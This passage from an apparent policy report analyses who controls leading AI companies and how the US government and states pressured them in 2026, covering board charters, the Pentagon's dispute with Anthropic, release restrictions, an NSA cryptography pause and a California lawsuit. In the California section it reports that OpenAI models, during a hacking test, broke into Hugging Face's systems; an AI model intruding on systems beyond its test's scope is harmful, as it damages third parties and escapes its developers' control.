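| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | How outside shareholders could prevail |
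|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trustees | Only on general votes, if the founders are deadlocked |
| OpenAI | The foundation | Possibly by removing a director, but not by choosing one |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they vote together | By winning over one of them |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Only with his consent |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Musk | Only with his consent |

Shareholders in Alphabet and SpaceX have less direct influence over AI than they appear to in the table. They own part of a search company or a rocket company that also trains models, and they can't vote on Google DeepMind or xAI separately. An investor who disliked what xAI was building couldn't sell her stake in it without also selling her stake in the rocket business.

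None of the five companies lets outside shareholders choose the board against the wishes of its founders, trustees or foundation, so the forecast of investor control is wrong about the present. The charters of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX favour company heads and founders. At Anthropic and OpenAI, trustees and foundation directors have the final say on most board seats. The forecasts rarely mention them because they don't govern a country, run the company or own most of it.

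### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

The OpenAI nonprofit's board also had full legal control of the company in November 2023, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. An independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

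Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing, but had no seat on the board. By the Monday after Altman's dismissal, it had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back as chief executive four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

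The directors gave way because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff, not because anyone had outvoted them or beaten them in court.

Staff, investors and Microsoft all wanted the same outcome, so this one case can't show how much each contributed. The staff were probably decisive, because they could leave within days, while investors withholding money would have taken months to do much damage. But the staff's threat was credible partly because Microsoft had the chips the researchers would need. If advanced AI did the researchers' work, a walkout would matter less, while the chips would matter at least as much as they do now.

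The dispute is better evidence of a chief executive's power than of investors' power, though it is sometimes cited as a victory for investors. They got what they wanted, but they wanted to keep a popular chief executive. Investors who tried to remove one might find the staff opposed to them. If Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing correctly, founders there who had their employees' support could overrule the trust by a vote, without anyone having to threaten to resign.

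### Money, chips and contracts

Investors can no longer put much pressure on Anthropic by threatening to stop funding new models. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it, and that the public offering then brought in most of another $93.5 billion. Selling shares on the market transfers them to another owner and takes no money from the company, though it can lower the share price, which hurts employees paid in stock and makes future fundraising more expensive.

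Anthropic's need for computing strengthens its suppliers' position. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion equals about twelve years of sales, so Anthropic has to keep growing or raise more money.

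Amazon and Google are both suppliers and investors. Their Class N shares carry no votes, but a supplier could delay a training run by delivering chips late, which no Class A holder can do. Suppliers also depend on their customers, since a supplier that has built data centres for one customer would suffer if that customer failed or left. Suppliers have more influence over how much a company can train than over what its models refuse to do.

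Contracts can give investors more specific powers. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI lets it use OpenAI's models until 2032, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring*. This right doesn't depend on who sits on OpenAI's board, and it gives Microsoft some control over the use of those models that an ordinary shareholder with an equal stake would not have.

A few very large companies have this leverage because they can offer something scarce besides money. A pension fund can offer only money, and its members are even further removed from decisions. In practice, Alphabet's managers and Page and Brin exercise Google's influence over Anthropic, so it strengthens another company's insiders more than investors in general.

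### Who would stop a dangerous release

Charters are less informative about what would happen in a crisis, because people with the legal authority to intervene may not use it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that clearly requires executives to defer to the board over a powerful but possibly dangerous model. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore share the company's mission or be reluctant to oppose its leaders.

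Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release such a model and the trust's four directors want to wait. The directors can order a delay and dismiss the executives if they refuse. But they would know that rivals might release something similar within weeks, that the founders and staff might unite against the trust, and that OpenAI's directors lost their seats after a dispute in which the law was on their side. A director might reasonably ask for more testing instead.

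A government might not accept the board's decision either. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, it was objecting to limits on the use of Claude that the company had the right to set under its charter.

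## Disputes between the US government and AI companies in 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

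*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, gives the dates of the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

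In procurement law, a supply-chain risk is a supplier whose products could endanger the government's systems. The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but ended up using the government's power as a customer. The government could stop buying Claude, but that wouldn't get him the Claude without limits he had asked for. The designation could only punish Anthropic and warn other companies.

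### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon based its action on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Judge Rita Lin found it "illegal and baseless" and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking that it would sabotage its own model.

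On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

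If limits on a model make it unreliable, and unreliability justifies exclusion, as the majority reasoned, then the Pentagon can exclude any AI company that insists on limits. Anthropic made this argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires.

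Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. This is weak evidence, because appeals courts refuse most requests for a full-court rehearing, and three reversals mean little without a count of the refusals. Even if the full court rehears the case, it could still side with the Pentagon.

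Neither side had given way when Morse wrote in late November. Anthropic had kept its limits, and a court ruling still let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth a little more than one day's sales at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The full cost was higher, since some contractors presumably dropped Claude too, but the label didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares in November. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might have accepted Hegseth's terms.

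### Release: Mythos, Fable 5 and voluntary testing

Anthropic voluntarily restricted the release of its model Mythos because the model was so good at hacking. OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It said that its model Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Security officials would probably have wanted much the same, so these decisions don't show whether the companies or the government would prevail in a disagreement.

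President Trump's June executive order gave the government a formal but weak role in such decisions. It created a process for companies to give officials 30 days of early access to a model, but does not require them to use it.

In September the White House added an accord on "super intelligence", which is also voluntary. Six AI companies signed it and promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House treated Anthropic as a partner in safety and included it in the meeting on the accord,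 four days after the company had lost in court to the Pentagon, which was treating it as a security risk.

The restriction on Fable 5, an Anthropic model related to Mythos, went further than either voluntary scheme because the government directed it. The executive order can't have been the legal basis, since a voluntary scheme doesn't let officials hold a model back. Amazon's cloud business reportedly had a role too. If so, Amazon took part in a decision about release even though its Anthropic shares carry no votes, probably because it supplies Anthropic with computing. The government gained a delay, since the restriction was temporary and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

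There may have been other cases like this. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He adds that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and compares this to secret regulation. He doesn't name the models or say what would have happened if a company had refused.

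If VandeHei is right, the published rules are a poor guide to who decides whether a model is released, and the United States is closer to conditional permission than the Cairo Review essay concluded from the voluntary June order. But the claim comes from one journalist who names no sources for it. "Pulled back" might mean anything from an order to a phone call that a cautious company chose to act on.

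### Use inside the company: research on breaking codes

The cryptography dispute concerned what companies may do with their own unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, passwords and private messages secret. VandeHei reported that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break it. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

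Some of what happened next is public, but the rest is based on claims by anonymous sources, most of them in a Reuters report that Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One anonymous source |
| November | Google almost entirely stops such research | Two anonymous sources |
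| 2 December | The NSA calls for a faster move to stronger encryption, and eight technology companies support it | Public statements |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's request | Press report |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic issue a joint statement that announces no pause | Public statement |
| 7 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering lasting restrictions | Two anonymous sources |
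| 8 December | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause | The NSA |

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

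The statement neither confirms nor denies a pause, but much of it reads as an argument against one. It defends testing models' code-breaking ability as good practice, because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The White House promoted the statement online. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes it as part of a coordinated effort to calm the public after a week of mixed warnings and sharp falls in Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The government therefore had a say in both when and how the companies told the public. Although the September accord was voluntary, officials were already citing it as a commitment. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies that they had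 promised in the accord to act responsibly.

Reports of the pause conflict. Reuters' sources say all three companies paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). Anthropic also published new cryptography results on 30 November, weeks into its supposed pause, though its models could have produced them before October.

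The companies probably stopped at least some of this work after officials asked them to. Three news organisations found evidence of a request, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. He called encryption something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. Altman would be unlikely to say this if OpenAI were ignoring such a request. He may also have agreed with the NSA about the danger, in which case OpenAI conceded little by stopping.

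The rules under discussion would go further than a pause. Geo News lists three: government security clearances for industry staff doing sensitive cryptography work, limits on customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses, and a requirement that the NSA get the first look at any important code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Washington last tried to impose comparable controls in the 1990s, when it failed to limit the use and export of strong encryption.

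*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that security experts and large technology companies say restricting the research would damage national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that estimate holds for cryptography, and Chinese laboratories worked on the problem throughout, the pause cut the American lead by about two-thirds.

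The clearance rule could also change who does the research, because American AI companies employ experts from many countries and would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for American staff. Non-American cryptographers also worry that the government could classify their results and then forbid them to read their own work.

This episode is the best evidence from 2026 for government control. Without a public order or a new law, the NSA seems to have influenced how three competing companies use their models in-house, which a veto over release would not cover. But governments have claimed authority in this field for decades, and the companies themselves brought the problem to officials. They would have far more reason to resist an order to stop using a model for ordinary AI research, because it would threaten their main business.

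### Income: talk of public stakes

In June 2026 President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in the leading AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stake of 50%, and OpenAI held talks about giving up as much as 5%. The idea didn't cause an open fight between officials and companies, since nobody tried to take shares by force and OpenAI was willing to discuss it.

Sanders's proposed stake would bring in ten times the share of profits that OpenAI's would, but neither would necessarily bring control. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, however many shares anyone else owns. At Anthropic, a government with half the ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the general vote. Sanders's proposal would give the public control only if the shares carried special voting rights or the companies rewrote their charters.

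A large stake in an AI company could make the government a weaker regulator, especially if it is short of money. Suppose the company expects to earn $2 billion from a model that officials think may be dangerous. Blocking the release would lose the government $100 million if it owned 5% of the company, and $1 billion if it owned 50%.

The US government had apparently not taken a stake in any of the AI companies by early December. Anthropic's filings before its November share sale describe no class of stock held by the government, and the December accounts of federal dealings with the companies don't mention a government shareholding in any of them. These omissions aren't proof, but a federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have been major news. The government therefore gained some influence over the release and use of AI in 2026, but apparently no share of the profits.

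### California's suit against OpenAI

American states can put pressure on AI companies too. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Inquirer (2026) calls the break-in inadvertent and reports that OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

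The suit concerns how OpenAI builds and tests models before anyone outside the company can use them. Like the NSA's request, it involves the company's internal work, but it is public, goes through a court and is slower. By early December the case was only three weeks old and had not yet forced OpenAI to change anything.

California's attorney general already obtained commitments about the OpenAI foundation's powers when the company restructured in 2025, so a settlement with binding safety terms is a realistic outcome. A state may also want something different from the federal government. The September accord encouraged companies to press ahead and police themselves, while California is asking a court to find that OpenAI failed to police itself.

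### Which decisions changed hands

The table sorts the disputes by the decision at stake, with separate rows for use by customers and use inside the company.

| Decision | Episode | Power the government used | Who gave way | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None known | None | Nobody | Companies still start and stop their own training runs |
| Release | Mythos | None, since Anthropic chose the limits | Nobody | The company controlled access |
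| Release | Fable 5 | Direction to restrict the model | Anthropic, for a time | A successor is on sale |
| Use by customers | Pentagon and Claude | Exclusion from military work | Neither side | One ruling for each side, with a request for rehearing |
| Internal use | Cryptography research | An informal request, which the NSA disputes | Probably the companies | The NSA is considering lasting rules |
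| Internal use | California and OpenAI | A lawsuit | Nobody so far | Undecided |
| Income | Public stakes | Talks | Nobody | Apparently no stake |

No known dispute was about whether a company could train a model, so none of these episodes meets the 2025 workshop's definition of a government-led project. Inspecting unreleased models gives the NSA some access to them, but far less control than the power to choose how to deploy them.

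The government had the most success when it asked companies for delay or restraint, and the least when it wanted them to do something they found objectionable. It got a pause on Fable 5 and apparently another on cryptography, both over dangers the companies had themselves acknowledged. But Anthropic would not agree to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had no easy way to make it agree. This fits the legal analysis, in which most of the government's powers were to forbid or delay.

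### Why these disputes are weak evidence about advanced AI

The government won two of four disputes if the Fable 5 restriction and the cryptography pause count as wins and the Pentagon's demand and the proposed stakes count as failures. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 15% to 85%, even if these four were a random sample of all such disputes. The count is also debatable, because the Pentagon did exclude Claude and no official had firmly demanded a stake.

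These episodes aren't independent, because they involve the same president and mostly the same two companies. OpenAI and Google had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic in March before the NSA approached them about cryptography. Anthropic was still challenging the blacklisting in court when it reportedly stopped its own code-breaking research, and it may have yielded partly to avoid a second dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public for much of the year, which gave both a strong reason to avoid looking reckless.

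The public record probably overstates how often companies resist, because quiet agreements go unreported while refusals may end up in court. The cryptography talks, for example, stayed secret for months. If the administration has turned back several models in private, as VandeHei reports, the government gets its way more often than the known cases suggest.

Trump's officials chose voluntary schemes for model releases but threatened to use emergency law in a contract dispute. The law required neither choice, so another administration might act quite differently. A president who feared AI more, or trusted the companies less, could ask Congress to make early access to models compulsory, while one who feared AI less could tell the NSA to stop requesting early access.

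More capable systems would also change what each side stood to lose. In 2026 the Pentagon could exclude Claude and buy a substitute from a competitor. If only one company had an AIR-10 system, excluding it would hurt the military more than the company, and officials would have much more reason to compel the company or seize the model. The company might also no longer need the government's contracts.

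Courts could also be too slow to restrain whoever controlled such a system. The steel companies got their final ruling in eight weeks in 1952, but the D.C. Circuit took nearly seven months to rule on Hegseth's designation, and Anthropic then had to ask for another hearing.
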